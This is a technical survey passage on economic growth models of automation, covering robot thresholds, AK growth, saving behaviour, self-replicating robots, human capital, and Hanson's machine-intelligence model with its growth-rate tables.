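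Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that the division of savings between robots and ordinary machines cannot be constant. Savers use both to store wealth, so they will hold both only if both earn the same return. If α = 0.3 and ordinary capital per worker is 0.2, an extra unit of ordinary capital yields 0.93 and the first robot yields 0.43. No investor would build the robot, although Prettner's households do. His growth-maximising division, which puts 1 − α of savings into robots, is also of little interest as a policy target, because investors who seek the higher return reach it on their own in the long run.

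Heer and Irmen think the flaw invalidates Prettner's main findings, including his estimate for the labour share. They calculate that the model greatly overstates the fall in the US labour share over the past 50 years. In a later paper with a co-author, they reproduced the American income shares from 1965 to 2015 with automation capital, but they had to add taxes and a cost of adjusting the capital stock. In that model the labour share would have fallen significantly less if tax rates on labour and capital income had stayed at their 1960s levels, so the match doesn't show that robots alone caused the fall.

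### The threshold

When an economy has no robots, ordinary capital yields α(K/L)^(α−1) and the first robot would yield (1 − α)(K/L)^α. The robot's return divided by the machine's is

[(1 − α)/α] × (K/L),

which passes one when

K/L = α/(1 − α).

Below this automation threshold, all investment goes into ordinary capital and the economy is a Solow economy. Above it, people invest in both, and in such proportions that K/(L + P) stays at α/(1 − α). The stock of robots is therefore

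P = [(1 − α)/α]K − L.

Putting this into the production function gives

Y = [(1 − α)/α]^(1−α) K,

so the economy has switched from Cobb-Douglas to AK. With α = 1/3 and 100 workers, the switch comes at K = 50, where output is 79. When K reaches 100 the economy also has 100 robots and output is 159. At K = 200 it has 300 robots and output is 317. The algebra is that of the one-sector human capital model, with robots in the place of skills.

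Workers have vanished from the formula but they still produce. Because investors keep the proportions fixed, K always makes up a fraction α of the sum K + P + L, and L + P makes up the rest. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

Y = R(K + P + L), where R = α^α(1 − α)^(1−α).

A machine, a robot and a worker each add R to output and earn R. The wage stops rising at the threshold but does not fall, because investors add just enough ordinary capital to offset the competition from new robots. The labour share falls only because other income grows.

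In Steigum's version, robots are imperfect substitutes for workers, and the sharp threshold disappears because the first robots are extremely productive, so people build some from the start. Output still becomes proportional to capital if σ between robots and workers is above one, but the factor of proportionality can be very small. Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, use σ = 2 and give robots a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for workers. Once workers are a negligible part of production, these values make output less than 5 percent of what perfect substitutes would produce with the same capital. There is little evidence on σ. Sasaki, Hagiwara and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Automation Affect Economic Growth and Income Distribution*, cite an estimate of about 1.9 between robots and human labour, which DeCanio derived from American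 cross-section data in 2016.

Ikeshita (2025), in *Subsidy Policy for Automation and Economic Growth*, relaxes the assumption in another way, by letting people be better at some tasks than at others, and finds nearly the same long-run outcome. As capital gets cheaper, firms automate more tasks, and the marginal product of capital falls toward a positive floor. Wages rise toward a ceiling that depends on how productive people are in the task that suits them best.

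### Sasaki's cases

An AK production function does not guarantee growth, because people also have to save enough. If they invest a fraction s of output, total capital per worker, (K + P)/L, grows at

sR − (δ + n) + sR × L/(K + P).

The last term is the investment that comes out of workers' output, and it shrinks as capital accumulates. If sR is larger than δ + n, growth slows toward the constant positive rate sR − (δ + n). If sR is smaller, capital per worker settles at a constant level.

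Sasaki sorts economies by their saving rate on this basis and adds a case for very fast population decline. The second column uses his parameters for Japan, which are α = 0.3, depreciation of 7 percent, and a population shrinking by 0.19 percent a year, the average rate from 2010 to 2020. These give R = 0.54.

| Saving rate | With Japanese parameters | Automation capital | Long-run growth per person | Labour share |
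|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below α(δ + n)/R | Below 3.8% | None | Zero | Stays at 70% |
| Between α(δ + n)/R and (δ + n)/R | 3.8% to 12.5% | Settles at a constant amount per worker | Zero | Settles between 70% and zero |
| Above (δ + n)/R | Above 12.5% | Grows without limit | sR − (δ + n) | Falls to zero |
| Any rate, if δ + n is negative | Population falling by more than 7% a year | Grows without limit | sR − (δ + n) | Falls to zero |

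In the bottom row, people disappear faster than machines wear out, so capital per person rises even if nobody saves. But total output grows at only sR − δ in the long run, so it can shrink while output per person rises. A population that declines by 7 percent a year halves in ten years, and no country is close to that. Japan's slow decline matters only a little, lowering the saving rate needed for growth from 12.9 to 12.5 percent.

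Sasaki puts the saving rate of Japanese households at about 10 percent, which is in the second row. At that rate, output per person stops growing in the long run unless technology improves, because capital becomes so large that all saving goes into replacing what wears out. The economy then has about two and a half robots per worker, workers receive 20 percent of income, and output per person is more than twice what the same saving rate would support without robots. If people saved 15 percent, output per person would grow by 1.3 percent a year forever.

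These numbers are a weak guide to Japan. The 10 percent is a household saving rate, but s in the model has to cover all investment, including what firms finance from their own profits. A larger problem is the value of R, the yearly return on capital before depreciation, because 54 percent is far above what capital earns anywhere. In the previous section's example economy, where capital earns a third of income and is worth three years of output, the return is 11 percent. With that return, Sasaki's critical saving rate would be 61 percent instead of 12.5. R is high because the model assumes that one unit of output always buys a robot that does one person's work. This makes robots so cheap that, by the table, any country with Japan's parameters that invests more than 3.8 percent of its output should already be using them.

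With technology fixed, growth in the fastest-growing of Sasaki's economies slows toward a constant positive rate in the long run. *Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth* (Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui, 2025) models an economy that produces everything with ordinary and robotic capital and no workers, and growth does not speed up there either. That economy has a path of constant growth, and the rate depends on how patient people are, how fast capital wears out and how easily one kind of capital replaces the other.

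### The price of a robot

Trammell and Korinek build a version in which robots have a price and technology improves. They write

Y = A(zK)^α [L + θ(1 − z)K]^(1−α).

K is now total capital, whereas Sasaki's K is ordinary capital only. A fraction z of this total is equipment that people use, and the rest is robots. A is the general level of technology, and θ is robot productivity, the number of workers that one unit of robot capital replaces. (In the previous section θ was the capital share.) A robot that does one person's job therefore costs 1/θ units of output.

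When all capital is equipment, one more unit of it yields αY/K. The same unit in the form of robots yields θ(1 − α)Y/L. The robots are worth building once

K/L > α/[θ(1 − α)].

When θ = 1, this is Sasaki's threshold. The two definitions of capital agree at that point because an economy about to build its first robot has only ordinary capital.

The condition is easier to judge as a limit on the price of a robot, 1/θ, which must be less than K/L multiplied by (1 − α)/α. In the example economy, capital per worker is three years of output and (1 − α)/α is 2, so a robot is worth buying if it costs less than six years of output per worker. Workers earn two thirds of output, so the break-even price is nine years' wages, or $540,000 for someone who earns $60,000 a year. This assumes that the robot does the whole job without an operator and lasts as long as other capital.

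Rising wages alone would trigger the switch because, in an ordinary growing economy, wages rise with output per worker while the return on equipment stays constant. If θ is constant, a robot always costs the same amount of output, but the wages it saves go up every year. Suppose that a machine able to do any job costs ten times the break-even price today. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, the break-even price reaches the cost of the machine after about 115 years, even if nobody ever improves the machine. If its cost also falls by 10 percent a year, this takes 19 years.

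Trammell and Korinek credit Habakkuk (1962) with the point that high wages encourage automation. They conclude from their version that if full automation is possible at some cost, however high, it will probably happen eventually, whether or not today's economic data show any sign of it. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one inequality, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that wages keep growing until they reach the threshold, which takes many decades of technological progress if robots start out expensive. The second is that the price of a robot doesn't rise with wages. This holds in the model because robots are made from the same good as everything else. If building and maintaining robots took mostly human labour, their price would rise with wages, and replacing workers might never break even.

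### After the switch

Past the threshold, people divide their capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same. A worker is then worth exactly what it costs to replace him, 1/θ units of capital, and output is

Y = Aα^α(1 − α)^(1−α) [θ^(1−α)K + θ^(−α)L].

Output is now linear in total capital and labour. Sasaki's formula has no labour term because his K is ordinary capital, which is a fixed fraction of machines, robots and workers combined.

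The coefficient on L is the wage, which does not depend on K, so saving more no longer raises wages. Wages grow at g_A − αg_θ, where g_A is the growth rate of technology and g_θ is the growth rate of robot productivity. If α is a third and A grows by 1.5 percent a year, wages grow by 1.5 percent a year when θ is constant, compared with 2.25 percent in the Solow model. They fall if robot productivity grows by more than 4.5 percent a year, because people move capital out of the equipment that makes workers productive and into robots.

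Growth accelerates in this version because A keeps rising. Suppose that capital is already so plentiful that the labour term is negligible, that gross investment is 15 percent of the capital stock a year and that depreciation is 5 percent. Capital then grows by 10 percent a year. If A were constant it would do so for ever, as in Sasaki's model. But if A grows by 1.5 percent a year, each unit of capital produces a little more every year, and with a constant saving rate investment rises in step:

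growth rate of capital = 15% × e^(0.015t) − 5%.

Growth accelerates but is not hyperbolic. After 20 years, capital grows by 15 percent a year and the stock is 12 times its initial size. After 46 years, gross investment has doubled to 30 percent of the capital stock, capital grows by 25 percent a year, and the stock is about 2,000 times its initial size. Output grows 1.5 percentage points faster than capital throughout.

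But the example begins far beyond the threshold. In an economy that has just started to build robots, with α = 1/3, the labour term is twice as large as the capital term. If the example economy invests 25 percent of output and A grows by 1.5 percent a year, output grows by about 2.6 percent a year at the switch, 2.9 percent after 20 years and 3.9 percent after 50. The switch would not be noticeable in the growth statistics, because robots and machines earn the same return at the threshold, so being able to choose between them adds almost nothing at first.

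Capital cannot sustain growth by itself at that point either. As with perfect substitutes in the previous section, A must first rise 1.8-fold, which takes about 40 years if θ stays constant. The example of 10 percent growth with 25 percent saving requires a return of 60 percent. Reaching that return takes about 112 years if only A improves, and about 21 years if robot productivity also rises by 10 percent a year. Wages would fall by nearly a third over those 21 years.

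How soon the acceleration becomes large depends mostly on how fast robots get cheaper. Rising wages can bring the economy to the threshold, but growth then responds slowly unless θ also improves.

### Can falling saving stop the acceleration?

All the growth rates above assume that people invest a constant fraction of output. If capital grows by 10 percent a year in the example and A improves by 1.5 percent a year, the saving rate would have to fall by 1.5 percent (not percentage points) every year to hold growth at 10 percent. A saving rate of 25 percent would have to fall to 12.5 percent after 46 years and to about 6 percent after 92. Some models produce a decline like this.

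In overlapping-generations models, people work and save when young and spend everything when old. The young have no wealth, so all saving comes out of wages. Gasteiger and Prettner put the robot production function into such a model. At their discount rate, the young save 37.5 percent of their wages. The wage in an automated economy is R, however much capital there is. Each generation therefore leaves the same amount of capital per worker as the one before, and output per worker stays constant even though the production function is AK. If A rises by 1.5 percent a year, wages and capital per worker also rise by 1.5 percent, and output per worker grows by about 3 percent, without acceleration. Saving keeps falling as a share of output because it is a constant share of wages, which are a falling share of output.

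In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018), better robots can leave people poorer. Some firms produce with workers and machines, and others with robots alone. When robots become more productive, savers move money from the machines that workers use into robots, and wages fall. The young lose wages but later earn a higher return on their savings. The loss outweighs the gain if they save a smaller fraction of their wages than α/(1 − α), where α is the capital share in the firms that employ people. With α = 1/3, people lose if they save less than half of their wages. Doubling the output of a robot then cuts wages by 29 percent, and people who save 37.5 percent of their wages have a net loss equivalent to 8 percent of lifetime income.

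Only the generation that earned the old wages and retires on the new returns is sure to gain. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues reached a similar result in *Robots Are Us* (2015), where smart machines, under some conditions, leave everyone worse off in the long run.

Sachs and colleagues show that the government can turn the loss into a gain for every generation by taxing the capital income of the old and paying the proceeds to the young. In Gasteiger and Prettner's simulations, a robot tax paid out to workers does much less. It shifts investment toward ordinary capital, which raises wages and saving, but the gain in output is a small fraction of one percent and reverses at high tax rates, and the tax never starts long-run growth.

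On the other side is Trammell and Korinek's result from the previous section, that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. It rests on the consumption-smoothing condition, or Euler equation. An investor who gives up a little consumption today and lets the money grow until year t should be no better or worse off for it. If extra consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c, d is the rate at which people discount the future, and Q is what one unit invested today has grown to by year t, this requires

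c₀^(−η) = e^(−dt) × Q × c_t^(−η),

so c_t/c₀ = (e^(−dt)Q)^(1/η).

The parameter η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When A grows exponentially, so does the return on capital, and Q rises as the exponential of an exponential. Raising Q to the power 1/η makes it smaller, but it still has this form, so consumption growth must accelerate. This is possible only if output growth accelerates too.

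As returns rise, the fraction of income that such investors save approaches 1/η (for η above one). This limit is a half if η = 2, the value that Gasteiger and Prettner use, and a tenth if η = 10. Because the fraction levels off while output per unit of capital keeps rising, growth accelerates. The exception from the previous section, a collapse in people's willingness to shift consumption into the future, corresponds to an η that rises toward infinity quickly enough as they get richer.

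The two arguments are compatible because they concern different savers. The Euler equation also holds for the retiree in an overlapping-generations model, but only over one lifetime, and he has spent everything by the end of it. Growth accelerates only if someone reinvests the returns on capital from one generation to the next. Sachs and colleagues acknowledge that a falling labour share is unlikely to have major effects if a single household lives for ever, and that in a richer version of their own model the economy may grow indefinitely once robots are productive enough.

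Bequests are therefore the obvious test, and Gasteiger and Prettner report that the economy still stagnates when they are included. But their calculation sets the level of technology at one. With α = 1/3 and capital that wears out completely within a generation, a unit of capital then yields only 0.53 units over 25 years, so savers lose almost half of what they put in and no family can build up a fortune. If capital instead returned 5 percent a year after depreciation, one unit would become 3.4 units in 25 years, and families that passed on 37.5 percent of their income would see their wealth grow by about 27 percent a generation. Setting technology at one also explains their finding that growth requires parents to care more about their children than about themselves. The stagnation result is well supported for an economy without bequests, but much less so for one with them.

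Evidence on who saves favours continued growth. Trammell and Korinek cite Berg, Buffie and Zanna's observation that people who live mostly from capital save a larger fraction of their income than people who live mostly from wages. If automation moves income from wage earners to capital owners, total saving should rise. Sasaki and colleagues model an economy of workers and capitalists in which only the capitalists own robots. If capitalists save more than (δ + n)/R of their income, output per person grows for ever, whatever the workers do, and the income gap between the classes widens without limit. In the 10 percent example, with a 60 percent return on capital and a constant population, this critical rate is one twelfth. A small group of owners that reinvested more than that would keep capital growing, and with a constant saving rate above that level their capital would grow faster every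 year as A improved.

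## Workers who can keep learning: models with both human capital and automation

In the robot models of the previous section, labor L is a fixed number of people with fixed abilities, so once automation capital can do their jobs cheaply, their wages stop rising unless technology improves. Real workers go to school, change occupations and get better at their jobs. If they did this fast enough, human capital H could grow alongside K, and machines might never catch up with workers' skills.

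Human skill is slow to copy. Each surgeon takes decades to raise and train, whereas a machine's training has to be done only once. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010, republished 2013), Sandberg concluded that growth would probably become extremely rapid if "mental capital", meaning people or machines able to do skilled work, became relatively cheap to copy. He based this on endogenous growth models, which explain technological progress rather than taking it as given, and on Robin Hanson's model of machine intelligence, the subject of the next section.

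A 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of those in the survey, shows how strong the effect of copying can be. Let C be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines that match them, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending R a year on machines adds Rx to the community each year, and x grows at a rate cC, so a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. If C and x are both 1 when machines first match people, eliminating x gives

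dC/dt = R + (c/2)(C² − 1).

The square makes growth hyperbolic. Suppose that computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, so that c = 0.17. If spending adds 100 percent to the community in the first year, C becomes infinite after about four and a half years. If it adds 10 percent, this takes 11 years, and if it adds 1 percent, about 21. Cutting the budget to one hundredth delays the date by only 17 years. But Solomonoff assumed that a community twice as large improves hardware twice as fast, with no diminishing returns. Sandberg also points out that the model describes one technological community, not the whole economy. The model keeps the number and ability of human researchers fixed.

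### Robots that can make robots

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, build a growth model in which people can both study and save to buy machines. An investor can own a thousand identical machines, but a person can hold only the skills that fit into one working life. The model economy produces consumption goods, machines, robots and education. Every sector needs both machines and tasks, and people and robots can each do any task. A burger chain may therefore still employ cooks because they are cheaper than robots at present wages, even if cooking can be automated.

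Nordhaus needed an elasticity of substitution σ above one to get growth from capital. Ray and Mookherjee allow a low σ between machines and tasks in almost every sector, because what matters is whether the robot industry can do without people. In their example, machines k and tasks T produce both consumption goods and new machines according to √(kT), and robots according to

robot output = 2kT/(k + T),

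which is the CES function with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. Tasks come from people and robots together, T = L + νP, where ν is the number of workers that one robot replaces. (P counts a period's worth of robot work here. The machines in the robot sector carry all the saving and wear.)

Even if machines were free, one unit of tasks could produce at most two robots, because 2kT/(k + T) approaches 2T as k grows. Those two robots could do 2ν units of tasks. If 2ν is above one, robots can more than reproduce themselves without human help. If it is below one, each generation of robots made without people would be smaller than the last, so the industry needs people however much capital it has.

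Ray and Mookherjee call ν > 1/2, in this example, the self-replication condition. For any σ below one and a weight a on machines, the condition is

ν > (1 − a)^(σ/(1−σ)).

With equal weights, a robot must do 0.74 of a worker's job if σ = 0.3 but only 0.002 of it if σ = 0.9. If σ is one or more, the condition always holds, because machines can make up for any shortage of tasks. Published estimates of σ therefore range from values that make the condition hard to meet to values that make it trivial, and they describe ordinary production, not the making of robots.

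Self-replication limits the price of a robot relative to the rent of a machine, because producers can always use robots to make robots. Wages have no such limit, so as people save and labour becomes scarce relative to machines, wages rise until robots are cheaper. When the self-replication condition fails, robots become more expensive as wages rise, and automation stalls. This was the objection to Trammell and Korinek's prediction of eventual full automation, and it no longer applies once the condition is met.

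### How patient savers have to be

Growth also requires somebody to keep investing. In the example, let q be the cost of a unit of tasks, measured in machine rents. A robot then costs νq, and the cheapest way to make one costs ½(1 + √q)². Setting the two equal gives

√q = 1/(√(2ν) − 1).

A unit of output costs 2√q, so a machine earns back 1/(2√q) of its price each year, which equals (√(2ν) − 1)/2. (The article gives the cost as √q, half the correct figure when output is √(kT), but this error does not affect the self-replication condition.) Ray and Mookherjee's patience condition requires the machine's annual yield to exceed depreciation plus the rate at which people discount the future, as in Jones and Manuelli's model. Only some households need to be this patient.

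The table applies these formulas with depreciation of 5 percent a year, a discount rate of 2 percent, a constant population and the article's logarithmic utility function. Wages are in units of the consumption good.

| Workers replaced by one robot (ν) | Yearly yield of a machine in a fully automated economy | Long-run growth per person | Long-run wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None: robots cannot replicate | Zero | 3.6 |
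| 0.6 | 4.8% | Zero | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 9.2% | 2.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 13.2% | 6.1% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 20.7% | 13.4% | 1.2 |

When a robot does 0.6 of a worker's job (ν = 0.6), robots could replicate themselves, but the return is too low for anyone to want to own them. The economy settles into a steady state, as in the Solow model, and workers receive half of income. The economy switches to AK growth at ν = 0.65. Growth is then constant because technology is fixed, but its rate depends strongly on ν. Raising ν from 0.7 to 0.8 nearly triples the growth rate.

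In this example, workers who own no capital earn less in an economy that grows forever than in one that has stopped growing, as the wage column shows. This is because the wage multiplied by the yield always equals one quarter, and endless growth requires a higher yield. The labour share falls from a half to zero.

### Rising wages and a vanishing labour share

Wages fall in the example, where robots are perfect substitutes for people, but they need not fall in the general model. If the self-replication and patience conditions both hold, income per person grows without limit and every growing sector comes to depend almost entirely on robots. If preferences are also "asymptotically homothetic", meaning that very rich people keep dividing their spending between goods in the same proportions as they get richer, the labour share tends to zero, but wages can still rise for ever.

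To see how, suppose that people and robots also help each other, so that the amount of a task they complete is

P + L + √(PL).

One person working with P robots has a marginal product of 1 + ½√P. With 100 robots, that is 6 units out of a total of 111, or 5.4 percent. With 10,000 robots, it is 51 units out of 10,101, or 0.5 percent. The wage has risen more than eightfold, while labour's share has fallen by nine tenths. Employers would keep some human work in this job at any wage, because a little human work among very many robots is extremely productive.

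Whether wages rise without limit depends on how many people one more robot could replace in each occupation when hardly any people are left there. If this number stays above some fixed positive level in every occupation outside education, every wage has a ceiling. If it gets arbitrarily close to zero in some occupation, or along an endless series of occupations, every wage grows without bound. The second result also requires that people spend something on every good and that retraining never takes more than some fixed amount of education, so that everyone can move to the better-paid work.

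Ray and Mookherjee offer the model as a possible explanation for the recent fall in labour shares. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute a substantial part of the fall to cheaper capital goods, even after allowing for price markups and workforce skills. But their explanation needs an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) above one, which contradicts studies of individual industries. A model with low elasticities avoids this contradiction. But agreement with a fall that economists already knew about is weak support for the model. The Stanford tracker's figures for electronics also give no sign that robots are close to making robots without people.

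### Why learning does not keep up

In the basic model, workers can only move between occupations. Ray and Mookherjee also work out what happens when workers can keep gaining skill within one occupation. They set no upper limit on skill, but assume that each further unit costs more to learn than the last, and that this cost rises without limit.

If the cost of a task that people still do rises forever, robots take over almost all of it, because the price of robots has a ceiling. If the task's cost stays bounded, the pay for an extra unit of skill is bounded too, and eventually the next unit costs people more to learn than it will ever add to their pay. People therefore stop improving in the occupations that robots have not yet taken over. They have reason to keep learning only where wages are rising fastest, which are the jobs employers most want to automate. The labour share again goes to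 zero.

This result depends on the rising cost of learning. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's one-sector model the cost never rises, and labour keeps a constant share. Ray and Mookherjee do not measure the cost, but it probably rises, because people have a limited number of working years. A population can still become more skilled for a long time by sending more people to school for longer, as rich countries have done, so a century of rising average education is not evidence that the rise can continue for ever.

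### Machines that replace only routine work

Growth models give very different results if machines compete with only some workers. In Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik's *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality* (2020), research creates machines that replace low-skilled workers and make high-skilled workers more productive. As the economy grows, the share of the population with a college degree rises, but so does inequality of income and wealth, and the labour share falls. Taxing skilled wages or robots to help low-skilled workers does not reliably raise their incomes, because the taxes also change how many people study and how much firms invest in research.

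Le, Nguyen and Vu (2024), in *Robot revolution and human capital accumulation*, let skill itself grow without limit. Low-skilled workers do routine tasks, and people with human capital do non-routine ones. Firms make each product with one of two technologies:

output = P^β H^(1−β) if the product is automated,

output = (BL)^β H^(1−β) if it is not.

Robots replace L, but nothing replaces human capital, H. The economy always uses the same number of products, ranked by complexity, and each new product replaces the simplest one. People with human capital work in production, teach themselves, invent products and automate existing ones. In the fuller version they also do the research that raises B. If they spend a fraction u of their time on learning, H grows at a rate proportional to u, however large H already is.

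Automation and invention then settle at the same pace. Robots take over simple products, while low-skilled workers move to newly invented ones, so neither group disappears. If B rises for reasons outside the model, output grows at the same rate as B. If it rises through research, output grows at the same rate as human capital. Better schools let people learn the same skills in less time, and the time saved goes into inventing and automating in equal proportion, but neither rate rises.

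Le and colleagues calibrated their model to a group of rich countries and then doubled the productivity of research on automation. With B growing exogenously at 2 percent a year, the range of automated products rose from 8.6 to 10.6 out of 40. Output was 2.2 percent higher in the long run, and growth remained at 2 percent. Low-skilled wages were 1.2 percent below their previous path, while pay per unit of human capital was 2.1 percent higher. The share of income going to low-skilled workers fell from 43.1 to 41.7 percent, and the share going to robots rose by the same amount.

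When B depends on research, the same change lowers growth from 2.0 to 1.9 percent a year, because automation draws skilled people away from inventing products. Output is 2.4 percent higher at first. If growth falls by exactly 0.1 percentage points (the figures are rounded), the slower growth cancels that gain in about 24 years.

These small effects are weak evidence of how much automation could change the economy, because the model's assumptions limit them in advance. Human capital receives exactly half of income before and after the change because its exponent is set at one half. Low-skilled workers keep their jobs because the model assumes their advantage over robots is greatest in the newest and most complex products, which is an odd assumption about people who can do only routine tasks.

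### The skill that machines cannot reach

If robots could also do the non-routine work in Le and colleagues' model, each product would need only capital, and accumulation alone could sustain growth, as in Sasaki's model. People with human capital would compete with robots and would no longer be assured of half of income. If instead robots could not do non-routine work but learning got harder in the way that Ray and Mookherjee assume, human capital would eventually stop growing. In the version where B depends on research, the growth rate of output would also fall to zero. The need for human input thus protects skilled workers' income, but it also means that growth is limited by how fast people learn.

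If people can keep learning without limit, it might never become profitable to replace them, even with machines able to do their work. In Le and colleagues' model, a skilled person earns more every year only because she becomes more skilled, and the pay for each unit of skill stays constant. A machine that did one unit of skilled work at twice that pay would therefore still cost twice as much a century later. Trammell and Korinek's argument that rising wages will make any all-purpose machine profitable assumes that wages rise for a given amount of skill. But for wages to grow 2 percent a year through skill alone, people would need to be about 50 times as skilled after 200 years as they are today, in a sense that matters to employers, and it is hard to see what schooling could achieve this.

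*Hardware and software* (2024) also assumes that some work remains beyond machines, but it divides inputs differently. Production needs physical action and instructions for that action. Physical capital and human physical labour both provide the action, so they are substitutes, while human thought and computer software both provide the instructions. The action (hardware) and the instructions (software) are complements. The framework includes the standard model of capital and labour as a special case.

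In *The hardware-software framework*, human thought and software would become substitutes only when software could do every cognitive task that the economy cannot do without. A program can replace a person at many individual cognitive tasks, but the tasks complement one another and some still need people, so human thought and software remain complements in the economy as a whole. Workers are safe only while at least one essential task still needs them, and progress on the other tasks makes that task more valuable until software can do it too.

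### New tasks, and work that only people can do

Le and colleagues follow Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in assuming that new work goes to people first. This has some historical support, since the jobs of lighting street lamps and resetting bowling pins have disappeared, and firms now employ data analysts and meeting planners. If economies keep creating new jobs like these, automating old ones need not reduce the labour share.

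Ray and Mookherjee object that the assumption produces the result. They see no reason why new tasks could not favour robots, or why invention could not restore people's advantage in old ones. In their model, research can improve machines, robots and people with equal ease in every sector. The labour share still goes to zero if robots can replicate themselves and capital per person keeps growing. Firms direct research towards the inputs where it is most profitable, and capital becomes so abundant that research on human productivity cannot stay more profitable for long. They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the possibility that some kinds of improvement are inherently easier.

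A related argument is that new jobs use capacities people already have. Data analysts read, calculate, write and talk to colleagues, and people moved into the job easily because they could already do these things. A machine that matched people's basic capacities to perceive, reason, communicate and handle objects could move into new jobs in the same way, and once one copy had learned a job, every copy could do it. Past job creation would then be a poor guide to the future, because earlier machines had only a few of these capacities. The argument is weaker while machines lack some of them or cannot easily learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

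People might keep doing some work that machines could do if customers prefer a person. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that demand for people may survive full automation in four areas: services such as childcare, where customers value human connection; sport and the arts; religious services; and the oversight of AI, where people decide which values it should serve. They compare people in such a future to horses and sailboats, which motor vehicles and motorboats replaced for most work. Total spending on horses and sailboats has since fluctuated without approaching zero. In some growth models with an ever larger variety of goods, spending on each older good stays constant while its share of total spending falls toward zero. If the price of human services rose, constant spending on them would support fewer and fewer workers. Trammell and Korinek say that economic theory cannot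 predict what human services will be worth.

Ray and Mookherjee analyse "protected" sectors, in which production needs at least some human work. They find that growth continues as long as robots can make machines, robots and some consumer goods. The labour share cannot exceed the share of spending that goes to the protected sectors. Because people cannot be copied, the price of their services rises without limit relative to everything else, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If customers shift enough of their spending to cheaper goods in response, the labour share still falls to zero.

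Workers can keep a lasting share of income if people continue to provide some services. If 20 percent of spending always went to live music, childcare and similar services, and nearly all of it paid people, labour would receive up to a fifth of income and total wages would grow as fast as output. It is uncertain, however, which sectors would keep needing much human labour. A concert needs a performer, but its audience could grow without limit, so a few musicians might meet all the demand. "Hand-made" pottery might come to need very little work by hand.

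Labour can keep a positive share of income even if robots eventually automate each good. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, people divide their spending equally among n goods, n rises as they get richer, and robots fully automate only the first √n goods. People still help produce 90 goods when n is 100, and 9,900 when n is 10,000. The labour share approaches a positive constant because the number of goods grows faster than the number that are fully automated. This requires people's spending to keep shifting towards goods that robots cannot yet produce alone.

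Ray and Mookherjee cite work by Joachim Hubmer, and by Nir Jaimovich and co-authors, which found that people with higher incomes buy more labour-intensive goods. Hubmer's study of the United States since the 1950s attributes long-run movements in the labour share to two opposing forces, the replacement of workers by capital and a shift in spending towards labour-intensive goods as incomes rise. However, Karabarbounis and Neiman found that most of the recent fall in the labour share took place within industries, so changes in what people buy have not been enough to prevent it.

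## Hanson's model of machine intelligence, and land as a limit

In Ray and Mookherjee's model, robots take over when wages have risen far enough to make people the more expensive choice. The same switch can happen because the machines themselves get cheaper, as computers have done for decades. The economist Robin Hanson announced a growth model built on this trend in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The finished paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, later inspired Trammell and Korinek's version with a robot price. Its production function is

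Y = A(L + P)^λ K^κ M^μ, with λ = 0.25, κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.02.

L is human labour and P is the number of machines intelligent enough to do a person's job, so the two are perfect substitutes. M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 70 percent. Hanson chose diminishing returns so that growth would settle at a steady rate.

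An ordinary computer and a machine worker each cost p units of output. This price halves every two years, so it falls at a rate h of about 35 percent a year. General technology A improves by 1 percent a year and the population grows by 1.5 percent. All rates in the model are compounded continuously. Nothing wears out, and investors can build any kind of capital instantly.

A computer loses value every year because new ones are cheaper, so it has to earn more than a building of the same price. If the interest rate is r and computer prices fall at rate h, a building must earn a fraction r of its price each year, and a computer must earn r + h. At 5 percent interest, with computer prices falling about 35 percent a year, a computer has to earn about 40 percent of its price annually.

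### From 4.3 percent to 45 percent

Steady growth requires a constant interest rate. Ordinary capital earns κY/K, so K grows as fast as output, at the rate g. Computers earn μY/M, which falls at the rate h along with their price, so M grows at g + h. Labour grows only with the population, at n, until machines can profitably replace people. Adding up the contributions gives

g = g_A + λn + κg + μ(g + h), and hence g = (g_A + λn + μh)/(1 − κ − μ).

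With Hanson's numbers, output grows at 2.07 percent divided by 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and doubles every 16 years. Computers' share of income is only 2 percent, but they account for about 40 percent of technological progress because they improve so quickly.

Investors start building machine workers when the wage, λY/L, reaches the yearly rent of a computer, μY/M. This happens at M/L = μ/λ = 0.08, or about one computer powerful enough to do a person's job for every twelve workers. Until then, the rent falls relative to the wage by about 37 percent a year. If a machine worker's rent is a thousand times the wage today, the two become equal after 18 years.

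After the switch, the number of machine workers can grow as fast as investors like, so L + P also grows at g + h. The growth rate becomes

g = [g_A + (λ + μ)h]/(1 − κ − λ − μ),

which is 10.4 percent divided by 0.23, or 45 percent a year. Output then doubles every 18 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report the same 4.3 percent before the switch but about 40 percent after it. That second figure is the yearly gain in computing power per unit of spending, not Hanson's growth rate.

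The result depends most on how fast computers get cheaper:

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before the switch | Growth after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 8 years | 3.2% | 15% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| 2 years (Hanson's assumption) | 4.3% | 45% |
| 1 year | 5.8% | 86% |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the price of machine-learning hardware halves roughly every 2.5 years, which would give growth of 37 percent after the switch. If the price of machine workers stays constant, growth rises by only half. The constant-price case matters because machines that do physical work also need bodies, and the model doesn't explain why motors and joints should get cheaper as fast as chips.

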